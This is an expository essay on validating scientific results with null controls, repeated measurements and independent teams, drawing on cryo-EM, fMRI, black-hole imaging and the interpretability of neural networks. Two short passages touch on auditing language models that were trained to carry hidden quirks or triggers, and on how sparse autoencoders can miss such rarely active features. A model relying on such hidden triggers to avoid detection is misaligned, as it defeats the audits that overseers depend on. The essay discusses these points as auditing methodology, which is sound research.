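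In *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, Heymann (2015) tried out a null control. He reasoned that enough noise images can reproduce any map, so he checked whether the real images did better than the same number of noise images. To measure resolution, he split the images into two halves, built a map from each and found the finest detail at which the two maps still agreed. He first tried two uncontroversial cases, a large blood protein from a limpet and the shell of a virus, and in both the real images gave much better resolution than noise. Empty patches of the micrographs gave about the same results as computer-generated noise, which suggests that the artificial noise was a fair substitute for real noise.

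The HIV images showed no recognizable particles. Heymann could not tell whether the protein should appear bright or dark, so he tried both. Either way, the resolution followed that of the noise images. With 100,000 images, the comparison of the two halves was consistent with the claimed 6 Å for both the real images and the noise. The two halves agreed because Heymann had aligned both to the same map, so the 6 Å figure was not evidence about the protein.

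Heymann then aligned the images again using only details coarser than 20 Å. Any real finer detail should still have appeared in the average, since the images would have been roughly in the right position. But the resolution never got better than 18 Å, even with many images. He concluded that the images were indistinguishable from noise.

The one exception was that with fewer than 100 images, the real ones did slightly better than noise. Heymann suspects this is because fine detail is weaker in real micrographs than in his artificial noise, which had the same strength at every scale. Noise with the same mix of scales as the micrographs would have tested this directly. He thinks it highly unlikely that better software could have found a structure, because Mao's team had supplied both the images and the map, and the two should have agreed at least in coarse detail. His test is strong evidence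 that these images don't support the map, but it can't show what the protein looks like.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels whose signal was significantly related to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that this happened because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

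A brain scan analysis tests every voxel separately. If there are 10,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will pass even in a dead salmon. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false result below 5%, the threshold for each voxel would be 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. With a correction for multiple comparisons, the salmon's apparent brain activity disappears.

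Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they search thousands of neurons for one that correlates with a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this using BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. It tests whether the main components of each layer's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with the reviewer's opinion. Some did at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but these correlations were weak and, according to the paper, probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

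The random network also passed a test that depends less on luck. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, predicted the opinions with some success on sentences it had not seen. Unlike a dead fish, a random network still passes on its input. The words "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even when the weights are random, and a classifier can learn the difference. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help here because the activations really do contain the information, though it would be a mistake to credit the network's training with it.

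### Attribution maps of random networks

Adebayo and colleagues made random networks a standard control for attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from output to input. After each step, they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map, using rank correlation and structural similarity. In another test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

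Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions matter in a late layer. But guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps looked clean and convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures.

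The results were less clear for methods that multiply by the input. For the input (0, 10), the earlier unit x₁ + 0.9·x₂ has the gradient map (1, 0.9) and the weight-times-value map (0, 9). If random weights of −0.4 and 0.7 replace the real ones, the gradient map becomes (−0.4, 0.7), but the weight-times-value map becomes (0, 7) and still marks only the second pixel. The weight-times-value method therefore seems to fail the test, even though (0, 7) correctly gives each pixel's contribution, since a black pixel adds nothing to a weighted sum, whatever its weight.

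Several researchers have since argued that the test is unfair to some methods. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task influenced the results. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, almost any network has to respond to the object, so maps of trained and random networks should look alike. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that when layers are randomized from the top down, the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test, so channels with large activations still tend to contribute most to the output. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the layer above gives them random weights from the same normal distribution. The first channel will still contribute more about 94% of the time, and an accurate map should reflect that. Binder and colleagues also found that meaningless, noisy maps can score very well, because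 any two of them look different.

These objections are convincing reasons not to use the test to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are weaker as a defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depended on the upper layers, where the network combines simple patterns into classes. Such a map can't show a researcher why a network chose "dog" over "cat", because it would look nearly the same if the network had never learned to tell them apart.

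### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAE features seem harder to fake, since a feature has to respond to a consistent set of inputs before anyone can describe it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random ones. In the first kind, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every weight matrix. The second kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent words or pieces of words (tokens) at the input. The third was the model before training. In a stricter control, the trained model received a different random vector for each occurrence of a token.

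Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries, and 32 features could be active at once. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A large language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the stricter control were near chance. The random networks' measures of reconstruction quality were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the descriptions of random networks' features scored relatively low.

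In an untrained model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Such features can arise because a random network turns each word into a vector that has no meaning but is much the same each time, and an SAE can learn that vector. The stricter control removes this consistency, and the scores fall sharply. Experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input and may strengthen it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

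The language model that writes the descriptions can also add meaning. A feature in one random network responded to the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the model described it as being about individuals or entities with authority over something.

A simple additional measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different tokens but still matched their descriptions. In random models, entropy tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the SAEs did find something more abstract in the trained networks, which the usual scores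 didn't reflect.

Other experiments had given a more favorable result. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts have their own rare words, so much of the sparse structure an SAE looks for is already in the text. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork has no symbol of its own on the board.

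In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. Working mainly with the language model Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 features but froze either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

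They report that these baselines matched fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts in the model. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

The word "matched" fits the mild version much better than the frozen ones. With fully frozen directions, editing scores reached only about 0.6, and explained variance was about 0.6, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE and 0.79 for the mild version. The mild version is hardly a null control, because it leaves the SAE a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start,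 and in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to it. The mild version's good scores may show that partial learning is enough to do well on these tests. That would be a problem for the tests, but it wouldn't mean that random directions do as well as learned ones.

The result for detecting concepts is more worrying. At one level of sparsity, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues think this happens because the dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so some will line up with a given concept by chance. This resembles the salmon's problem, except that the concept is present in the network, even though the score doesn't show that the SAE discovered it.

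A fair baseline also needs the same number of features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, compares 162 SAE features with 162 random directions. The two sets still differ in sparsity, because about half of all random directions are active on any given token, while SAE features are mostly inactive. If the SAE features predict better, the reason could be either their sparsity or their directions.

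### Ranking a result among null networks

One random network gives a rough idea of what a method can find where there was no learning, but another random network might give a different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that takes this variation into account. The researcher chooses a kind of null network and a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then makes B null networks and repeats the whole analysis on each. If k of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

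p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, a real network that beats all the null networks has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If two null networks match or beat it, the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14. The numerator counts the real network plus any null networks that match or beat it. If the real network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, and would come first by luck one time in 21. The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how strong the evidence can be. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

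The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks each time. On 1,000 film review sentences, probes predicted the reviewer's opinion much better than chance from every layer of the trained BERT. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is available from the words alone.

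The third experiment tested whether latitude and longitude could be predicted from a smaller Pythia model's activations for place names. Here the null networks kept the learned embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers kept it higher. By the final layers, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above those of the null networks, so its layers had learned to preserve or add information about geography. Anyone who compared the model only with guessing would also have credited those layers with the information already in the embeddings.

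A researcher who tests many layers also has to correct for the number of tests, as with the salmon's voxels. For a network with twelve layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and reaching it requires at least 239 null networks. That is practical for a probe, which trains in seconds. But Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each of their SAEs, so a test with even 20 null networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer. Comparisons of SAEs therefore tend to use very few random versions, and a real network that beats a single random one has a p-value of 1/2.

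Audits can have the same difficulty. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how well interpretability methods, including SAEs, reveal hidden quirks that researchers trained into language models. To estimate how high a score can get by chance, it looks for each family of quirks in models that have a quirk from a different family. This is a sensible null, because these models have also been through special training and differ mainly in what they learned. But the paper provides only seven control scores for its SAE tests, so ranking a real result among them cannot give a p-value below 1/8. It instead fits noise floors to the seven scores, and acknowledges that the fit is imprecise. Some of the floors were higher than every control score, and others were lower than several of them.

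### Choosing what to randomize

The result of such a test depends on what the null network lacks. A fully random network lacks everything training produced, so doing better on the trained network than on the random one shows only that the method has detected some effect of training, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a low bar. Milder nulls keep more of the real network and test narrower questions.

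| What the researcher changes | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| All weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| All weights except the embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the learned word vectors? |
| The weights of one block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Training stops early | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons, or only on how the activations lie relative to one another? |
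| Labels shuffled | Could the probe do as well with labels that mean nothing? |

Suppose a probe detects sentiment with 80% accuracy in the trained network, 78% after the researcher randomizes one block, and 70% in a fully random network. Guessing would give 50%. Of the 30 points above guessing, 20 are available without training the network, and the block accounts for at most a small part of the other 10. If randomizing the block had instead lowered accuracy to 70%, the block might have computed the sentiment, but it might also have passed on information from earlier blocks that its random replacement scrambled. Later layers would also have received input unlike any they received in training, as happens when pixels are deleted.

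Some nulls can't test some claims. Rotating the activations leaves a linear probe's accuracy essentially unchanged, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights cancels the effect. But rotation is a demanding test of a claim about a single neuron, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of many.

Even when every weight is randomized, the researcher still has to choose their scale. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained originals did, especially in the larger models. They suspect this is because training often changes the size of the weights a great deal. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its untrained original might therefore mistake an effect of scale for something more interesting.

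Researchers can run the same test on feature visualizations, using a person's judgment as the score. They could make one picture for a unit of the trained network and 20 for the corresponding units of null networks, with the same regularizers and generator, then ask someone who has not seen the pictures before to pick out the trained network's. A person who saw no difference would be right one time in 21 on average. If all the null networks were fully random, the task might be too easy, because the trained network's picture could stand out just by containing recognizable objects. Randomizing only the block that contains the unit would be a closer comparison. With a generator trained on photographs, all 21 pictures would look realistic, and the viewer would have to find something that came only from the trained unit.

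## Repeating the reconstruction on independent data

A null control can show that a method creates structure from noise, but most real data contain both noise and signal. To find which details of an image are reliable, scientists repeat the measurement and check which ones appear both times. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers can do this with a single experiment by splitting their thousands of images of the same molecule into two sets.

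### Two maps from one experiment

CryoSPARC's *The FSC and Gold-Standard Refinement*, a guide to a widely used reconstruction program, explains the procedure. The software divides the particle images into two equal sets and gives both the same blurred starting model. It then processes the sets separately, aligning each to its own model, building a new three-dimensional map from the aligned images, and using that map as the next model. After each round, it compares the two maps and weakens the details on which they disagree, so that less noise enters the next alignment. When the agreement stops improving, it averages the two maps into a final one.

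The comparison uses the Fourier shell correlation (FSC). In a map's Fourier transform, all waves of the same length lie on a spherical shell around the center. For each shell,

FSC = Σ V₁V₂* / √(Σ|V₁|² · Σ|V₂|²)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the complex values of the two maps' transforms, the star means the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the shell. The FSC is 1 if the maps agree perfectly at that level of detail and about 0 if they are unrelated. It usually starts near 1 for coarse shapes and falls as the detail gets finer. Researchers normally report the resolution as the point where the FSC first drops below 0.143.

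That threshold looks low, but each half map uses only half the data, and the final map is better than either. Suppose that in some shell the true structure contributes power s to each half map, and independent noise contributes power n. The noise in one map is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the FSC is s/(s + n) on average. Averaging the two maps halves the noise power, so the final map's correlation with the true structure is √(s/(s + n/2)). Written in terms of the FSC, this is

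√(2·FSC / (1 + FSC))

If the signal has a power of 1 and the noise a power of 6, the FSC is 1/7, or 0.143. In the final map the noise has a power of 3, and the correlation with the truth is √(1/4), or 0.5. Rosenthal and Henderson proposed 0.143 as the threshold in 2003 on this basis. Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, consider the resulting figure rather optimistic. In their experience, it usually matches the resolution of the sharpest spot in the map, while a threshold of 0.5 gives a figure closer to the resolution of most of the map.

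Most of the box around a molecule contains only noise, which lowers the FSC. Researchers therefore apply a mask that sets everything outside the molecule to zero. But both maps get the same mask, so they share its outline. In an example from CryoSPARC's guide, a small, detailed mask creates two eyes and a smile that are not visible in the unmasked map, yet the FSC is still good.

High-resolution noise substitution, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a check for this kind of false agreement. The software randomizes the phases of all details finer than some limit, which destroys any real agreement there, then applies the mask and calculates the FSC again. Any correlation that remains in the fine detail comes from the mask. The usual correction is

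(FSC_masked − FSC_random) / (1 − FSC_random)

If the masked maps have an FSC of 0.40 and the randomized ones still have 0.30, the corrected value is 0.10/0.70, or 0.143. This is only just at the threshold, although the uncorrected value appeared comfortably above it.

In the original proposal, the researcher randomizes the phases in the particle images before alignment, then repeats the whole reconstruction on these images, which have no real fine detail. This is a null control for the fine detail alone, and it can reveal false detail that arises during alignment. Sorzano and colleagues point out that RELION, the most common implementation, randomizes the finished maps instead. This can measure the effect of the mask, but it can't detect mistakes in the alignment, because the alignment is already over.

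### Errors that both halves share

Heymann describes the use of independent halves as ordinary scientific repetition, but both halves share the same microscope, software and starting model. Sorzano and colleagues write the reconstructed map as the sum of the true structure, a bias and a random error. The random error differs between the halves and shrinks as the number of images grows. The bias is systematic and can be the same in both halves, however many images there are.

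In the earlier example, the signal had a power of 1, the noise had a power of 6, and the FSC was 0.143. Suppose both halves also contain the same false structure, unrelated to the true one, with a power of 8. The FSC rises to 9/15, or 0.6, and the formula above predicts a correlation of 0.87 with the truth, but the actual correlation falls from 0.5 to √(1/12), or about 0.29.

Such a bias can come from the starting model, an overly tight mask, a wrong assumption about the molecule's symmetry, or the selection of particles. Sorzano and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of the images that particle-picking programs select do not show real particles. Both halves contain these false particles, and if a template guided the selection, both are biased towards the template.

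Sorzano and colleagues attribute false detail mainly to errors in the estimated orientations of the particles. They find a common explanation, fitting too many parameters, unconvincing because a typical reconstruction has about 8.6 million unknowns and 4 billion pixel values. Many programs estimate orientation by comparing each noisy image with a set of reference views and assigning it to the closest one. A view that already has many images has a cleaner average, which makes it look closer to new images, including some that belong to other views, so the program assigns it still more. Both halves of the data go through the same program, so both can end up with too many images assigned to the same views.

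In their experiments, two programs disagreed about the orientations of up to half the images, and repeated runs of one program could also disagree. They therefore recommend comparing the estimates for each image across several programs or runs, instead of waiting to compare finished maps. They call splitting the images into halves "neither necessary nor sufficient" to guarantee a lack of bias. There is strong evidence that it is insufficient, since published structures that used it have been wrong. To support the claim that it is unnecessary, they give an example in which they reshuffled the images between the halves in every round and saw no obvious sign of false detail.

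### A second observation of M87*

Astronomers can change the instrument between observations. The EHT observed M87*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, again in April 2018, a year after the observations used for its first image. The Greenland Telescope had joined the array by then. *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new station filled in more of the Fourier transform, especially in the north-south direction. The stations in Mexico and Hawaii also lost some observing time to technical problems and bad weather, so the gaps in the data differed from those in 2017.

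The 2018 images again showed a ring about 42 microarcseconds wide. Fitting simple ring models directly to the data, without making an image, gave about 45 microarcseconds. The overall median was 43.3, compared with 42 ± 3 in 2017. The data from both years also had a deep minimum in signal strength at nearly the same telescope separation, about 3.4 billion wavelengths. A regularizer cannot have caused this minimum, because it was in the data before any imaging.

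The ring's brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. The closure phases had also changed, which errors at individual stations can't explain. Akiyama and colleagues consider the shift consistent with turbulent material around the black hole. The shift also makes the constant diameter more convincing, because a method that produced the same image regardless of the data would have kept the bright side in place.

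The second observation was not fully independent of the first, because most of the telescopes were the same and the team again assumed a compact source, no more than 100 microarcseconds across. Other observations also support the result. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017--2021 EHT observations* (2025) gives an average diameter of 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds for 2017, 2018 and 2021. *Monitoring the Morphology of M87\* in 2009-2017 with the Event Horizon Telescope* (2020) analyzes older data from smaller prototype arrays, which were too sparse for images but consistent with a ring of about 40 microarcseconds. Because that analysis fitted ring models to the older data, it is better evidence for the ring's size than for its shape.

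### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

Interpretability researchers can repeat a method on new data or with a new random seed, the number that determines its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and trained their sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. Half maps are made from different data but share a starting model, so comparing them cannot reveal the influence of the starting point, which this experiment tests.

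Two SAEs are harder to compare than two maps, because their features come in no particular order. The researcher first has to pair up the features, usually by cosine similarity. Suppose one SAE learns the directions A1 to A3 and another learns B1 to B3. The table gives the similarity of each pair.

| | B1 (0, 0.28, 0.96) | B2 (0.6, 0.8, 0) | B3 (−0.8, 0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
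| A2 (0, 1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A3 (0, 0, 1) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The best one-to-one pairing has the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.16. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, only A3 has reappeared. A2 is closer to B2 than to B3, but pairing A2 with B2 would leave A1 with B3, which points in almost the opposite direction from A1. If features could share partners, A2 would match B2 and count as having reappeared too. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing shared partners made little difference in practice.

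There are too many ways to pair tens of thousands of features to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder's directions and the decoder's directions separately. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows two directions to differ by up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in activation space are almost perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

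Two SAEs trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each with 32,768 features, had 42% of their features in common. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of each SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

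These percentages depend on the SAE's type, dictionary size and training length, so 30% is not a property of SAEs in general. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were more reproducible than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% of features again in smaller ℓ1 SAEs trained on GPT-2.

A feature can have a convincing description and still not reappear in another SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. On average, though, features shared by more SAEs had better descriptions.

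A common starting point can inflate agreement between SAEs, much as a common starting model can in microscopy. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, began from the same random seed. They think this probably helped other researchers match features between neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models.

The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained reference SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on far fewer. The table shows how many features from the smaller runs matched the reference, by the criterion Paulo and Belrose used. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and the ReLU type uses an ℓ1 penalty.

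| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data. One SAE can therefore reproduce activations almost as well as another while sharing few of its features.

Even these modest figures may be too high, because the SAEs probably began from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features. The directions in the first of these pairs have an average similarity below 0.2.

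Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features from two runs with the same objective converge as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same features. If different dictionaries are equally good, no amount of data will make the runs agree.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Restricting the possible solutions can make the result more repeatable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. They grouped the network's activations on 1.28 million photographs into 32,000 clusters and required each SAE direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centers. A relaxed version allowed small departures. For the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions from different seeds was 0.54 with the TopK SAE and 0.93 with the relaxed archetypal SAE. Both explained about 89% of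 the variance.

Stability improved with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but part of the improvement follows directly from the design. The cluster centers stay fixed during training, and in the code that Fel and colleagues give in their paper, each direction starts out as one of them. If every run uses the same centers, all runs start from the same directions, and an SAE whose directions never changed during training would get a perfect stability score.

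Fel and colleagues got better evidence from a test that did not depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of known objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% with the TopK SAE. The restriction therefore seems to improve the features as well as make them more repeatable, at least for collages of this kind.

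Another approach is to select features that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less reproducible during training, which suggests that less stable directions are also useful for reconstruction.

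### Circuits from resampled prompts

Researchers who look for circuits face a similar problem. They commonly estimate how much each connection in a network matters by replacing its value with the one it would have for an altered prompt and measuring the change in the output. They then average the results over many prompts and keep the most important connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how repeatable the results of this procedure are, using three language models and three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

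They used bootstrap resampling, drawing 100 new data sets from the original prompts, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed. They searched for the circuit again using each data set and compared the resulting circuits' connections by intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. Two circuits of 20 connections with 15 in common have 25 distinct connections in total, so they score 15/25, or 0.6. The average was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections.

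Newly generated prompts gave an average overlap of 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the original ones did, probably because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which makes its averages noisier. Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect, reducing the overlap to below 0.1 in some cases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8.

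However, many of these circuits were poor explanations of the model. On average, the bootstrap circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs. Their disagreement with each other is therefore weak evidence about whether good circuits would also vary.

### Different valid descriptions

Runs can disagree without any of them being wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation between samples and seeds, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that the instability of their circuits is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since limited data or approximations in the method could cause some of the instability.

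The SAE directions in the earlier table show how two dictionaries can both be right. One SAE can reconstruct the activation vector (2, 6, 0) as 2 of A1 plus 6 of A2, and the other can use 6 of B2 plus 2 of B3. Both reconstructions are exact, use two features, and have an ℓ1 penalty of 8. Yet neither A1 nor A2 has a match in the other dictionary, because the two dictionaries describe the same plane with different axes.

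Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the criterion ignored the encoder. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that almost never reappeared still tended to lie in much the same subspace from run to run. The effective dimension of that subspace was around 60% of the whole space, so some overlap would have occurred by chance. But the result suggests that many unstable features are different axes for the same region rather than random noise.

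The unstable features also mattered less to the network's output. Removing them worsened its predictions much less than removing stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling and punctuation, while stable features more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

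This is a good defense of SAEs as tools for reconstructing activations or describing a region of activation space. Paulo and Belrose themselves call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". It is a weaker defense of claims about single features, such as that a network represents some concept as one unit. If another equally good dictionary divides the same plane differently, that unit may be a product of the SAE rather than part of the network.

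Claims that a network lacks a feature are even more fragile. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one SAE, a researcher who trains a single SAE will miss it 70% of the time. With five independent SAEs, the chance of missing it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and with ten it is about 3%. This matters for audits because an auditor may be looking for a rarely active feature, such as a response to a hidden trigger. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

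## Independent teams working blind

Training an SAE twice or comparing two half maps shows how much a result depends on chance, but the same researchers usually choose the settings both times. If they expect a ring, they may adjust the settings until one appears, and they will probably do the same with the next set of data. One way to test for this is to give several teams the same data and keep them apart until they have all finished. This is a form of blind analysis, in which people analyze data without knowing the right answer or one another's results.

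### Four teams and one black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration had good reason to worry that expectations could influence its first image of M87*. Its array had fewer sites than usual, and there was no earlier image of a black hole at this scale to compare with. But theory had already suggested a dark shadow, 19 to 38 microarcseconds wide depending on the black hole's mass, surrounded by a bright ring.

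The collaboration therefore split its first imaging effort among four teams. Each team could prepare the data and choose its settings as it liked, but it could not discuss its images with the others. The ban also covered remarks about the data, such as which stations seemed unreliable, because such remarks could lead every team to discard the same measurements.

Two teams focused on regularized maximum likelihood, the astronomers' name for minimizing an objective such as J(I). The other two mainly used CLEAN. CLEAN starts with the rippled image produced by setting all unmeasured frequencies to zero, finds its brightest point, and subtracts the pattern that a single point of light there would have produced. It repeats this many times and builds the final image from the subtracted points.

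All four teams worked on the data from April 11, 2017. After seven weeks without contact, they uploaded their images to a comparison website. The collaboration used blind numerical measures to check that the images were consistent before comparing them directly. Every image showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The images differed substantially in the ring's thickness, its brightness, and how the brightness varied around it.

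The two-pixel example shows why it helps to use different methods. Two teams that return (5, 5) and (10, 0) for a reading of 10 agree on the total but not on the contrast. But if a calibration error raises the reading to 12, they return (6, 6) and (12, 0) and agree on the wrong total.

The M87* teams also shared one set of measurements, with the same calibration and the same gaps, so their agreement is no evidence against errors from either source. It does make one person's tuning an unlikely explanation for the ring. Working apart also kept the teams from reinforcing one another's expectations, although all of them could have known the prediction from the start. The deep minimum in the data, mentioned earlier, is some reassurance that the ring didn't come from a shared expectation.

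One of the differences shows the risk of taking a majority vote. The array had pairs of telescopes at the same site and pairs at distant sites, but none at distances in between. This made it hard to tell how much of M87's radio emission came from the small region in the image. Three teams' images had a total of 0.42 or 0.43 janskys (a unit of radio brightness), and the fourth had 0.94. The collaboration later estimated the total directly from the EHT data as 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.03. The fourth team's value is inside this interval, and the other three are outside it. Adding observations at longer wavelengths narrows the interval to between 0.56 and 0.82, which excludes all four. These estimates rely on rigid assumptions about the stations' errors, but the agreement between three teams was not strong evidence that they were right.

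Other groups have since analyzed the published data. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data* lists four independent analyses that recovered a ring using various techniques. Miyoshi and colleagues reached different conclusions, which the collaboration attributes to a flawed understanding of its data and methods. None of these later groups could work blind as the first four teams did, because the image was already public.

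### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Teams with the same data don't always agree so well. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people making decisions involving risk. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. Each of the study's nine hypotheses related activity in a particular brain region to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. The teams had up to 100 days to analyze the scans as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

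For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams said yes. For three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the most that could have disagreed was half. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way.

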